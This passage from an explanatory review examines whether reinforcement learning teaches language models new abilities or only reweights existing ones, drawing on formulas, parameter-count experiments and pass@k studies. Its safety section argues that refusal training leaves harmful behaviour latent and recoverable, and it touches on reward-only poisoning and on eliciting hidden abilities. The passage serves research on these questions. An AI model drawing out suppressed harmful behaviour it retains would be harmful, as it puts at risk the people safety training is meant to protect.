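The row of zeros rarely applies in practice. A language model's last calculation gives every possible token some positive probability, so almost no answer has a probability of exactly zero. With a weak enough penalty, the formula therefore allows almost any answer to become likely. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) used a β of 0.001 in one set of mathematics runs. At that value, the formula multiplies the odds of success by roughly 10⁴³⁴, so it implies no practical limit on what a model can learn.

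In practice, sampling (step 1 of the argument) limits what training can reach. The formula describes where training would end with unlimited samples and a perfect optimizer. For the behaviour with a base probability of one in a million, that optimum is 0.998 at β = 0.05. But a run of 2,000 steps with 1,024 rollouts per step would produce the behaviour only about twice, unless its probability first rose for some other reason.

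Many runs also omit the KL penalty. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) describes it as optional in current practice, and Morris and colleagues left it out when training on grade-school word problems. Without the penalty, all models that always succeed score equally on the objective, however much they differ from the base model. Such runs may still end close to the base model, because each step is small and starts from the model's own samples, but the formula does not guarantee this.

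A third departure matters most for few-example training. The derivation treats each prompt separately, as if the model could change its answers to one prompt without affecting the others, but a real model uses the same weights for every prompt. When Wang and colleagues trained on the wind problem, the exponential formula applied only to the model's answers about wind pressure. The gains on 500 other problems came entirely through the shared weights, which the derivation leaves out. So the formula cannot explain those gains, which are what made few-example training interesting, and it cannot rule out that something new appears on the other prompts. To rule that out, the reweighting view needs the argument from information.

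### How much information a run supplies

The wind problem is a few sentences long. Its listed answer, 12.8, has three digits, or about 10 bits, which is enough to pick one of 1,024 equally likely options. The checking program is short and works for any problem. A textbook that taught algebra from scratch would contain millions of bits. By this count, the training data could at most indicate which of the model's existing skills to use.

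An obvious objection is that the model also learns from its many rollouts. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) gives a way to estimate how much information this training provides. A supervised example provides information with every token, but a rollout with a right-or-wrong reward provides about one bit. A typical run on 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 samples each, therefore provides about 320,000 bits, and the training run for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero provided 5.3 million. By the same estimate, the 2,000-step run on one geometry problem provided about 2 million bits, six times as many as the run on 10,000 problems.

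That figure is an upper limit. Morris and colleagues point out that a reward carries a full bit only when success and failure are equally likely, and Wang's model had nearly mastered its problem by step 100. If it succeeded 99% of the time from then on, each later reward carried only 0.08 bits, and the total for the run falls to about 260,000 bits. That is still a large number, so the objection holds.

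A better reply is that the problem, the checker and the model's own samples determine the rewards, so none of these bits came from outside. Anyone with the same base model, training code and random seeds could regenerate the whole run from that one problem.

But the same reasoning would wrongly imply that AlphaZero could play well before it was trained. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay that describes itself as speculative, contrasts today's language models with earlier systems such as AlphaZero, which learned board games from scratch by reinforcement learning. The rules of a board game and the training code also make a short description. A long computation can build an ability from very little outside information, so a small training set does not by itself show that the model already had the ability.

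### How small the change to the weights can be

The reweighting view has firmer support in experiments that limit how much a model can change. A model can retain no more information from training than its trainable parameters can hold, however many rewards the run generates.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports experiments that trained only a few randomly chosen parameters in models with billions. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands. The relationship between the number of parameters trained and the share of the gap recovered followed a logistic curve across several tasks, model families and sizes.

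Morris and colleagues pushed the idea further with reinforcement learning. They built on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Their version adjusts the whole model through a short list of numbers, each of which moves many weights at once in directions fixed in advance. Training 13 such numbers (26 bytes at 16 bits each) with GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Training 120 numbers raised the score to 95%. Supervised fine-tuning under the same limits reached 83% and 84%, respectively. They argue that imitation makes a model absorb every detail of the example solutions, relevant or not, whereas in reinforcement learning, details unrelated to the reward tend to cancel out over many rollouts.

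This answers the objection about rollouts more directly than any count of rewards. It also avoids the comparison with AlphaZero, because a single addition to the base model's weights produces the improved model, whereas producing a strong player from a game's rules takes an enormous computation. About 200 bits are enough to specify that addition given the original model, and applying it requires no further learning.

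Part of the 15-point GSM8K gain may come from how the test was run rather than from what the model learned, as with the formatting gains in the one-problem experiments. A separate comparison in the same work, with a different training setup, lists the untrained model at 88.2% on GSM8K, a figure taken from earlier research, and the 13-number version at 91.8%. In that comparison, the average score on six mathematics tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 numbers and to 55.2% with full fine-tuning, so the 13-number update produced about two-thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning.

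Results also varied by model. On the mathematics-specialized version of Qwen, training 196 numbers produced less than a third of the full gain, while training 392 produced 70%. Llama barely improved when Morris and colleagues trained fewer than five numbers, and Qwen models generally needed about a tenth as many as Llama to reach the same performance. Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models needed smaller updates. One theory Morris and colleagues offer is that the model already has the knowledge to solve these problems and only its style has to change, for example towards longer answers. Their experiments covered only mathematics.

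Zhu and colleagues found similar compressibility in models they trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming, general-knowledge reasoning and database queries. They transferred what each model had learned into a very small update and rounded its values to save space. The compressed models kept 84% to 97% of the originals' accuracy, with updates that were on average almost 15,000 times smaller. Those percentages include accuracy the base models already had, but the result still extends the finding to models first trained without any limit on the size of the change.

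A third kind of experiment measures how much new information a model can learn from reward. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) planted secrets in a training set of 2,000 prompts. Each secret was a random number that the model could not work out from the question. They trained a small Qwen model on this set, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with GRPO. Supervised training stored 92% of the information in the two-digit secrets and 60% in the eight-digit ones, while GRPO stored none in either case. During GRPO, the model never sampled an eight-digit secret. For each two-digit secret that appeared 64 times in the data, it produced 1,536 answers, of which between 0 and 10 were right.

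The same experiment shows where the one-bit-per-rollout argument stops working. On three-digit addition, which the model already got right 77% of the time, GRPO and supervised training reached about the same accuracy. GRPO stored about 57 bits specific to its training examples, compared with 193 for supervised training. Rewarding an answer reinforces all of its content, so a model that often produces such answers can store far more than one bit from each. The limit applies to content the model rarely or never produces. For poisoning, this suggests that someone who controls only the rewards would struggle to plant a specific fact or phrase that the model does not already generate. However, Tan and colleagues tested one small model for three passes over the data, and longer training might store more.

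### Telling elicitation from teaching

These experiments suggest a general test. If bringing out an existing skill takes few bits and teaching a new one takes many, then the number of bits a model absorbs should reveal which has happened. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, turn this into a measurement, excess description length (EDL):

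EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n × L_test(θ*)

The sum runs over the n examples in the training set. Each term is the number of bits needed to encode the correct answer yᵢ using the predictions of a model trained only on the earlier examples. The higher the probability the model assigns to the answer, the fewer bits are needed, down to almost none. L_test is the average number of bits per answer on new examples after training.

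Donoway and colleagues explain the formula through two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model. To give Bob her trained version, Alice sends him the training answers one at a time, compressed with the current model, and both update their copies after each answer. The sum in the formula is the total length of her messages. Subtracting the length needed to send the same number of new answers with the final model leaves the part that the model absorbed as general knowledge of the task.

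Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no answers, and the model starts by guessing, so each answer initially takes one bit to encode. If it learns the rule after 10 answers and predicts perfectly from then on, the EDL is about 10 bits. If it improves gradually over the whole set, averaging half a bit per answer, and ends up perfect, the EDL is about 500 bits. If the answers are random, each one takes one bit throughout training and so do new answers, so the EDL is zero however long the model trains.

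In elicitation, the model already has the skill and each extra example adds less than the one before, so EDL per example falls steadily as the dataset grows. In teaching, the model lacks the skill, and EDL per example can rise at first because the parts of a new skill may be of little use until the model has encountered most of them. A small add-on such as LoRA starts to fall behind full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits absorbed per trained parameter for elicitation, and at more than 1 for teaching.

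*Bits That Count*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, applies the measure to tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. When a model already had an ability, a few bits from a single example were often enough to bring out a large part of its maximum performance. Teaching a model an ability it lacked, to a comparable level, took orders of magnitude more bits.

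This argument risks being circular, since one could label any skill latent because it took few bits to bring out. An intervention that Donoway and colleagues describe helps address this problem. Teaching a model a component skill in advance, such as multiplication, changed a task from the teaching pattern to the elicitation pattern and cut the information required by a factor of 10 to 100. The experimenters knew the model already had the component skill because they had taught it.

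The framework also offers an explanation of how one example can have such a large effect. Asked "What is 2 + 2?", a model might reasonably answer "4", "a simple addition problem", or "2 × 2". It can give all three, and one example shows which is wanted. If eight possible rules predict eight different answers, a single answer identifies the right rule and supplies three bits. A yes-or-no label supplies at most one bit about the rule on average, because it cannot provide more information than the uncertainty in the label itself. Donoway and colleagues suggest that such a label can supply many bits, but the reweighting view does not depend on that claim, since the ten bits in an answer like 12.8 could already identify one rule among a thousand.

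The main limitation for the debate about reinforcement learning is that Donoway and colleagues developed EDL for supervised fine-tuning and leave its extension to reinforcement learning as future work. In reinforcement learning, Alice has no fixed list of answers to send because the model writes its own. The EDL results show that some abilities take only a few bits to elicit, but they do not measure how many bits the model absorbed in Wang's one-problem runs.

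### From abilities to refusals

Developers use reinforcement learning to make models refuse harmful requests as well as to improve their mathematics. If reinforcement learning mainly changes how often behaviours appear, safety training makes refusals more common but leaves the suppressed behaviour in the model. The exponential formula fits safety training better than mathematics training, because training on human preferences commonly includes the KL penalty. According to *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), the penalty helps keep a model from overfitting to an imperfect reward, and developers often adjust β during training to hold the divergence near a target.

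Suppose a base model refuses a certain harmful request 1% of the time, and training gives refusals a reward of 1 and compliance a reward of 0. At β = 0.1, the optimal model refuses 99.55% of the time and complies in about one reply out of 223. A user who asked 1,000 times would have a 99% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. At β = 0.05, compliance falls to about one reply in five million, so the remaining compliance rate depends heavily on the penalty.

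Dropping the penalty would not remove the remainder either, because the pressure to suppress a behaviour fades as the behaviour becomes rare, well before it disappears. When a model complies with a request only once in 10,000 replies, about one in 1,250 groups of eight rollouts contains a harmful answer. The other groups contain only refusals and give no signal.

The reward does even less to remove the knowledge behind the harmful answer. A model trained to refuse questions about making a poison still needs chemistry to answer ordinary questions, and it isn't rewarded for forgetting it. The formula also covers only the prompts used in training, so any protection on other prompts has to come through the shared weights. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) applies the reweighting view to safety training and reports that one model's refusals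 generalized poorly to unfamiliar situations.

This extension is a weaker claim than the general reweighting view. It requires only that safety training fails to erase what it suppresses, which could be true even if reinforcement learning can also teach new abilities. It does not establish how easily someone could bring the suppressed behaviour back. Researchers can study that by training models to hide an ability and then trying to recover it, as *The Elicitation Game* (2025) does. A dangerous ability that a few bits can release requires different precautions from one that the model lacks.

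### From one problem to all reinforcement learning

Steps 1 to 5 make a good case that the ability was already "in the base model" in the runs where one problem was enough, but that phrase can mean two things. It can mean that the base model already solves such problems in some of its samples, which anyone can check by sampling, or that a very small change to the weights makes it solve them. The parameter-count experiments establish only the second. The essay on information-theoretic inefficiency notes that a small change to the weights of a large model can produce a large change in behaviour. A 26-byte update might lead a model to combine familiar steps into a method it almost never carried out before, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that method is new.

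Step 6 does not follow from the others. That a few examples suffice for some gains shows that those gains needed little information, but not that every gain from reinforcement learning is of the same kind. Using the same algorithm does not prove this either, since reinforcement learning also took AlphaZero from random play to mastery. A run on one problem has to rely almost entirely on what the base model can already do, while a run on thousands of varied problems can reinforce an early success and then build on it.

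Wu and colleagues, for example, found that training on the full set produced a large gain on the SynLogic puzzles, which training on one puzzle did not reproduce. That gain may still come from reweighting many small skills that each needed their own examples. It may also include something the base model could not do.

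## The case that reinforcement learning can teach new abilities

Supporters of the acquisition view accept that each update only shifts probability among answers the model can already produce. But each update also changes which answers the model is likely to sample, so answers that were once too rare to appear start to earn rewards, and the next update reinforces them. Many small updates can therefore lead to behaviour that the base model would almost never produce.

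### How small shifts compound

Suppose a task takes ten steps, any mistake ruins the answer, and the base model gets each step right 10% of the time. If the steps are independent, it completes the task about once in ten billion attempts (0.1¹⁰). If training raises the success rate to 90% per step, the model completes the task about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

| Success rate per step | Whole task succeeds | Group of 8 rollouts contains a success |
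|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 1.25 billion |
| 30% | 1 in 169,000 | 1 in 21,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 1,024 | 0.8% |
| 70% | 2.8% | 20% |
| 90% | 35% | 97% |

A run that rewarded only the full task would never get started, but one that began with single steps would get a signal at once, because 57% of groups of eight would contain a correct answer. As the model got better at single steps, it would begin to earn rewards on two-step tasks, then on five-step tasks, and, once it reached 70% accuracy per step, on the full task. Researchers call such a sequence of increasingly hard problems a curriculum.

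In this example, reweighting is hard to distinguish from learning. Raising the chance of a correct step from 10% to 90% multiplies the odds by 81, which is modest reweighting by the standards of the exponential formula. The same change makes success on the whole task about 3.5 billion times more likely.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, tested this mechanism on unfamiliar algebra systems, including one that does arithmetic in base 7 with letters for digits. (They are a different team from the Wang group behind the one-problem experiments.) They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on single operations only, then tested them on 800 problems that needed two to five. Of the problems that a base model had failed in all 128 attempts, the trained models solved 22.6% at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of about 60% on those. The product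 of a model's accuracies on the separate steps predicted its accuracy on the whole problem, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

All of this is compatible with the reweighting view. A model that gets each of five steps right 30% of the time succeeds about once in 400 attempts, so it would usually fail all of 128 attempts, but a thousand attempts would probably reveal the ability. Wang, Li and colleagues say that training may add no new knowledge, yet they call the result a new capability.

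Real tasks are also less tidy than the example, because the structure of a problem matters as well as its number of steps. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver must write an arithmetic expression that reaches a target number. Models first mastered expressions that divide the work evenly between two parts, and they remained unreliable on some deeply nested expressions.

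### What each side means by "new"

Under the strictest definition, an answer is new only if the base model gave it a probability of zero. Almost no text meets that condition, so nothing training could produce would count as new. By the same standard, a program that types random letters would already be able to prove every theorem.

Supporters of the acquisition view usually prefer a practical definition, on which a model lacks an ability if it still fails after a very large number of attempts. It is hard to decide how many attempts are enough, because after n failures and no successes, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. That upper limit is 2.3% after 128 failures, 1.2% after 256 and 0.3% after 1,024. Whether an ability counts as new therefore depends on how many attempts the model is given.

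Researchers can also define a new ability by the model's method instead of its score, so that an ability is new if the model solves problems by a procedure that its earlier training data did not contain. This definition is the closest to the everyday meaning of learning something, but researchers can check it only when they know what the earlier data contained, and they do not know this for models trained on much of the web. The most informative experiments therefore use invented tasks, and the best of them also train the model from scratch.

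### Combining known skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, invented functions that transform strings of text and taught a language model what each one does by ordinary next-token training. They then applied reinforcement learning and found that rewarding the model for using single functions improved that skill but did not teach it to apply one function to the output of another. When they rewarded it for combining functions, it learned to handle unseen combinations and longer chains than it had trained on. The skill also carried over to a different task, as long as the model already knew that task's basic operations. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these effects.

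In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) reported a result that favours the reweighting view. They used arithmetic in a system of eleven numbers with scrambled labels. They first gave one copy of a small Qwen model worked solutions to single problems. They gave a second copy the same solutions, plus worked two-part problems in which the first answer feeds into the second. Both copies then went through reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts. Only the second copy improved, so they concluded that reinforcement learning can extend a model's ability to combine steps but does not create it.

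The two findings may be compatible. Yuan's model could earn rewards on simple combinations during reinforcement learning, whereas Krishnamurthy's started with combinations of three parts. A model that cannot yet join two parts would rarely get a reward for joining three, so Krishnamurthy's experiment may have left out the simpler combinations the model needed to learn first.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, object that Yuan's model may have learned to combine operations during pretraining. To avoid this problem, they trained a small model from scratch on an artificial language of 20 symbols. Each rule of the language replaces a string with a single symbol, such as dff with b, or the reverse. The pretraining data applied one rule at a time. During reinforcement learning, the model had to reduce a long string to a target symbol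 within 256 tokens.

On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time takes more than 256 tokens, so the model has to merge several rules into one rewrite. For example, if ae becomes c and bc becomes a, it can turn bae directly into a. On the two hardest of five levels, the base model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems at both levels within 16 attempts. Merged steps started to become more common after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered single-rule steps by about iteration 12,500.

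The reward checked only the format and the final symbol, so the model could have earned it with illegal rewrites. Abdulsalam and colleagues checked every step and found that illegal rewrites stayed rare under GRPO. They were far more common when the model was trained to imitate its own successful answers, since imitation copies every step of a lucky answer, including illegal ones. GRPO also makes steps that are common in failed answers less likely.

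The researchers then repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits. Supervised examples showed the model how to remove one gate at a time. The harder circuits, 40 at each of four levels, again required shortcuts. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 circuits at the respective levels within 16 attempts, while the starting model rarely solved any in 1,024. The trained model also applied one shortcut that neither the examples nor the training problems had required, correctly in 7 of 9 circuits.

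Proponents of the reweighting view can reply that every merged step must have appeared as a rare sample before the algorithm could reinforce it. A further test supports part of this reply. When the pretraining data contained few runs of consecutive reductions, shortcuts never reliably emerged, even if the data had as many reductions in total as the data for a model that did develop them. Abdulsalam and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning builds procedures from ingredients the base model supplies. Such a procedure is a new ability under the definition based on method. The experiment is the clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can teach one, though it covers only narrow synthetic tasks.

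### Where the gains appear

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) argue that the rival views describe problems of different difficulty. They trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on word problems that take 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then ran reinforcement learning on problems of various lengths. When testing the models, they counted an answer as correct only if its steps were also correct.

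On problems of 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, as the reweighting view predicts. Training on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved occasionally, raised pass@128 on longer problems, including those of 15 to 20 operations, where the base model had scored close to zero. Across the experiments, well-chosen training problems raised pass@128 by up to 42 points, but problems that were too hard produced no gains.

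Reinforcement learning still depended on some exposure during pretraining. Zhang and colleagues also changed the setting of the problems, for instance from a zoo to a school, while keeping the arithmetic the same. Reinforcement learning extended the skill to the new setting when about 1% of the pretraining data consisted of very simple problems set there, but failed when the share was 0.1% or zero. Standard mathematics and coding tests cover familiar material, which could explain why researchers who rely on them tend to find that reinforcement learning only reweights existing abilities.

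Other work suggests a limit to what the model can combine. In *OMEGA* (2025), training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on separate mathematical skills often brought it above 69% on each skill, but the gains did not reliably carry over to problems that needed two skills together. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports better results on writing programs that simulate bouncing objects. After training, the model fully solved 60–70% of problems with unseen combinations of features, up from almost none. The paper's explanation is that pieces of code can be merged without inventing new reasoning steps. In both studies, scores stayed near zero on problems that needed a qualitatively new approach, which gives the reweighting side some support.

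### Curricula and prolonged training

In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) gave a small Qwen model a maze-like task. Ten paths, each ten points long, lead out from a centre, and the model must find the path to a given endpoint. The model never earned a reward. Three methods other researchers had designed for sparse rewards or more varied answers also failed.

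Mixing in an equal number of problems with five paths of five points overcame the difficulty, with no change to the algorithm. Much easier problems did not help. When the extra problems had only two paths, the model learned to explore two branches and then stop, and when the paths were only two points long, it learned to look up the answer without searching. A mixture of all the sizes also worked, so the researchers did not have to know in advance which difficulty level was missing.

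A model trained only on the five-by-five problems scored about 65% on the ten-by-ten ones, so its skill did not depend on having been rewarded for the hard task. Someone who thinks reinforcement learning only reweights existing abilities could reply that the model already knew how to search a branch and backtrack, and the easier problems made it do so consistently. The experiment covers a single puzzle, and Qu and colleagues found that adding easier problems in mathematics eventually held back progress on the hard ones.

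In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to raise models' ability in competition mathematics step by step. They used 1,948 training problems and five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. In each of three rounds, the model first made up to 256 attempts at every problem, repeated with three random seeds, to identify the problems at the edge of its ability. It then learned from 20 to 43 worked solutions by a stronger model to problems near that edge. Finally, it trained with GRPO on problems chosen to be hard but still likely to give some reward.

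The tests were MATH500 and the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, with k up to 256. On average across models and tests, the curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Before the curriculum, the Llama model failed 170 of the 560 test problems in all 256 attempts. Afterward it solved 90 of those but failed 21 that it had solved before. Ordinary training did better in some cases, including Qwen3-8B on MATH500, where it reached 96.4% against the curriculum's 94.8%.

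This is weaker evidence for the acquisition view than it first appears. The worked solutions are supervised examples, and Cai and colleagues did not test how much the solutions help without reinforcement learning. Some of the starting scores also look too low. The 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 15.2% on MATH500 before training, although a DeepSeek model a fifth of its size averaged 37.4% over six mathematics tests in the one-problem experiments. A limit on answer length or some other feature of the test setup may have lowered the scores. If the length limit did, part of the gain would again come from learning to finish answers.

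Supporters also point to training runs that last much longer than usual. ProRL, a 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues, argued that prolonged training can teach a model to solve problems that the base model fails even when sampled many times. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report from NVIDIA, describes one such run on a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The run used about 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic and instruction following, and took roughly 16,000 GPU-hours.

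The NVIDIA team kept a small KL penalty but periodically replaced the reference copy with a recent version of the model. The exponential formula then applied relative to the latest reference copy, so the model could move further from the original with each replacement. Pass@1 rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in coding and 54.8 on logic puzzles. These gains are large, but pass@1 doesn't measure whether the original model would have solved the same problems with more attempts. Part of the gain on puzzles may also come from learning the expected answer format.

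*Composition-RL* (2026) also leaves it unclear whether reinforcement learning taught a new ability. A 4-billion-parameter model solved 40.27% of chains of three problems after training on separate problems, and 69.39% after training on linked pairs. The improvement extended to longer chains than the model had practised, but a model that already succeeds 40% of the time has the ability in some form.

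### Why one example cannot supply a ladder

On the view that reinforcement learning can teach new abilities, few-example results reveal little about large training runs. Training on a single problem can reinforce a behaviour that the model already shows in some of its answers. But once the model has mastered that problem, it has no harder one on which to use the improved skill.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues most directly support this distinction. In their arithmetic system, a model can work forward from the starting number or backward from the result, and each method suits one of two problem types. They taught copies of the model one or both methods on problems of two to five steps, then applied reinforcement learning to either the same range or a harder one. The table gives accuracy on problems of six to nine steps.

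| Methods taught beforehand | Before reinforcement learning | After training on 2–5 steps | After training on 6–9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 24.5% | 18.4% | 50.8% |
| Forward only | 57.0% | 48.0% | 58.3% |
| Both | 47.0% | 60.0% | 95.7% |

Training on the easier problems helped only the copy that had two methods to choose between. Training on the harder problems also improved the methods, most clearly in the backward-only copy, whose accuracy on the problem type suited to its method rose from 38.9% to 96.0%. The experiment used 1,024 prompts, so it does not directly test few-example training. It does show that some problems can teach a model which method to choose but are too easy to improve the methods.

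However, Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new method emerge, and they regard selection as the larger source of improvement. Evidence for reweighting also comes from larger training sets, such as the full sets of mathematics problems on which Morris and colleagues trained 13-number updates. But their tests covered familiar kinds of mathematics, where we would expect reweighting anyway, given Zhang's results. Neither finding settles what a much larger run with steadily harder problems can do.

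### What solved open problems can show

In 2026, AI systems solved several open mathematical problems that specialists had worked on for decades. Nobody had written down a solution before, so the models cannot have memorized one. This rules out the crudest version of the reweighting view, on which a model can only repeat complete solutions from its training data, but few defenders of the view hold that version.

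These results cannot show that reinforcement learning gave the models the ability, because the companies have not published how often their base models would solve the same problems. Unlike a plain base model, the systems may also run many attempts in parallel, use tools and check intermediate results, so they could succeed through a huge amount of search even if the model rarely succeeds on a single attempt.

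The ten-step example shows how much the missing success rates matter. Suppose a proof needs 1,000 independent steps. A model that gets 99% of steps right would complete it about once in 23,000 attempts, and one that gets 99.9% right would complete it 37% of the time. If reinforcement learning produced that improvement, one side could call it a slight reweighting of each step, and the other could call it the difference between failing and proving the theorem. A fairer test would give the base model the same system, tools and computing budget, and compare how often each version finds a proof.

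For safety, how much training can change a model's behaviour matters more than whether the resulting abilities count as "new". Even if every update only reweights existing behaviour, a long run can make a model routinely use an ability that no practical amount of sampling would have revealed before training. A developer who fails to find an ability by sampling the base model therefore cannot assume that the trained model will lack it.

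## What pass@k evidence can and cannot show

The two views predict different results when a model gets many attempts at each problem. If reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more frequent, the base model should catch up with the trained model given enough attempts, but if it adds abilities, the trained model should keep solving problems that the base model does not. Yue and colleagues made this comparison in 2025, and much of the later debate concerns their results.

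### The crossover that started the dispute

The study compared base models with versions that other teams had trained by reinforcement learning. For mathematics, it used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B, on six tests that ranged from grade-school word problems to AIME. It also tested models on programming and on mathematics problems with diagrams. It drew 128 answers per problem on most of the mathematics tests and 1,024 on the small ones, such as AIME 2024, which has 30 problems.

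At k = 1 the trained models were well ahead. As k grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them. On Minerva, a test with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves with GRPO and followed both scores on competition problems.

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
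|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On new problems, the last 300 steps added 3.2 points to pass@1 and cost 4.4 points of pass@256.

Other checks supported the same conclusion. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, although this check covered only two problems. By contrast, a model that learned by imitating a stronger model's reasoning scored higher than its base model at every k tested.

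Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning helps models find existing solutions more efficiently but narrows the range of problems they can solve. Their data contain exceptions. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B with six algorithms, all six versions scored slightly above the base model on MATH500 at k = 256, at 96.4% to 97.4% against 96.2%.

### How firm the crossover is

The points on a pass@k curve come from the same samples, so the score at k = 101 adds almost no information to the score at k = 100. Separate error bars at each point therefore cannot establish that two curves cross. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) uses a stricter test, which requires the trained model to be reliably ahead at some smaller k and reliably behind at some larger k, with the chance of error controlled across the whole curve at once.

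Of nine publicly released models, only one met this standard, and only narrowly. None met it after a correction for testing nine models. Four of the nine were models that Yue and colleagues had used. All four visibly fell behind their base models somewhere between k = 25 and k = 74, but three did not meet the standard.

This weakens the original evidence but does not refute it. Yang used different problems and a shorter length limit than Yue and colleagues. A sample of 1,000 problems can also easily miss a deficit of one or two points. For one of the nine models, Yang estimated only a 21% chance of detecting the deficit the data suggested.

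The length limit matters because base models ramble, and an answer cut off by the limit counts as wrong. With 8,000 tokens per answer, one base model hit the limit in 30.6% of its attempts, and its trained version, DeepScaleR-1.5B, did so in 12.2%. On the same 1,000 problems, the two models' pass@k curves did not cross at 8,000 tokens, crossed visibly but not reliably at 16,000, and crossed reliably at 32,000.

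Yang then ran a cleaner comparison at 32,000 tokens, using 1,060 competition problems that were not in DeepScaleR's training set. The table shows the trained model's lead over its base model.

| Trained model | Lead at k = 1 | Lead at k = 128 | Reliable crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 points | −2.0 points | Yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 points | −2.1 points | Yes |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | +5.3 points | +0.8 points | No |
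| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 points | −0.1 points | No |

On this test, the ProRL model solved fewer problems in 128 attempts than its base model did, although its developers argued that prolonged training expands what a model can solve.

Released models differ in many ways besides reinforcement learning, so Yang also trained five versions of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and tested them on 3,000 new problems with k up to 4,096. The four GRPO versions fell behind the base model at around k = 200 and were 10 to 17 problems behind by k = 4,096, though only one met the strict standard for a crossover. The fifth version, trained by supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, was 24 problems ahead of the base model by then. The crossover is therefore real in some models, but it is small and depends on the test conditions.

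### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Mathematics graders usually check only the final answer. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a random guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, and 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer about 64% of the time. A base model could therefore catch up with a fine-tuned one at large k partly through luck.

Yue and colleagues tested whether lucky guesses could explain the base model's correct answers. They asked a base model to answer AIME 2024 problems directly, with no reasoning, and removed those it got right occasionally but in less than 5% of attempts. The curves for the remaining 18 problems looked much the same. They also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 grade-school problems that it solved less than 5% of the time, and for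 five of six problems from the filtered AIME set, leaving out an ambiguous case. The curves also crossed on programming problems, where a program rarely passes a full set of tests by luck.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) considered hand checks too limited, so in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* they introduced CoT-Pass@K, which uses the standard estimator but counts an answer as correct only if the written reasoning is also correct. Another language model judges the reasoning several times. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by a method called DAPO. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K for AIME 2024 and 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The advantage was much less clear on MATH500 and AMC, where the base model soon found sound solutions, and it was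 absent on Minerva.

A reward for answers alone can improve reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning gives the right answer 90% of the time and faulty reasoning 30%, and a fifth of the model's attempts are sound. The average reward is then 0.42. In a large group, sound attempts receive an average advantage of +0.97 and faulty ones −0.24, so GRPO favours sound reasoning without checking it. The argument fails on problems where faulty reasoning reaches the right answer more often than sound reasoning does.

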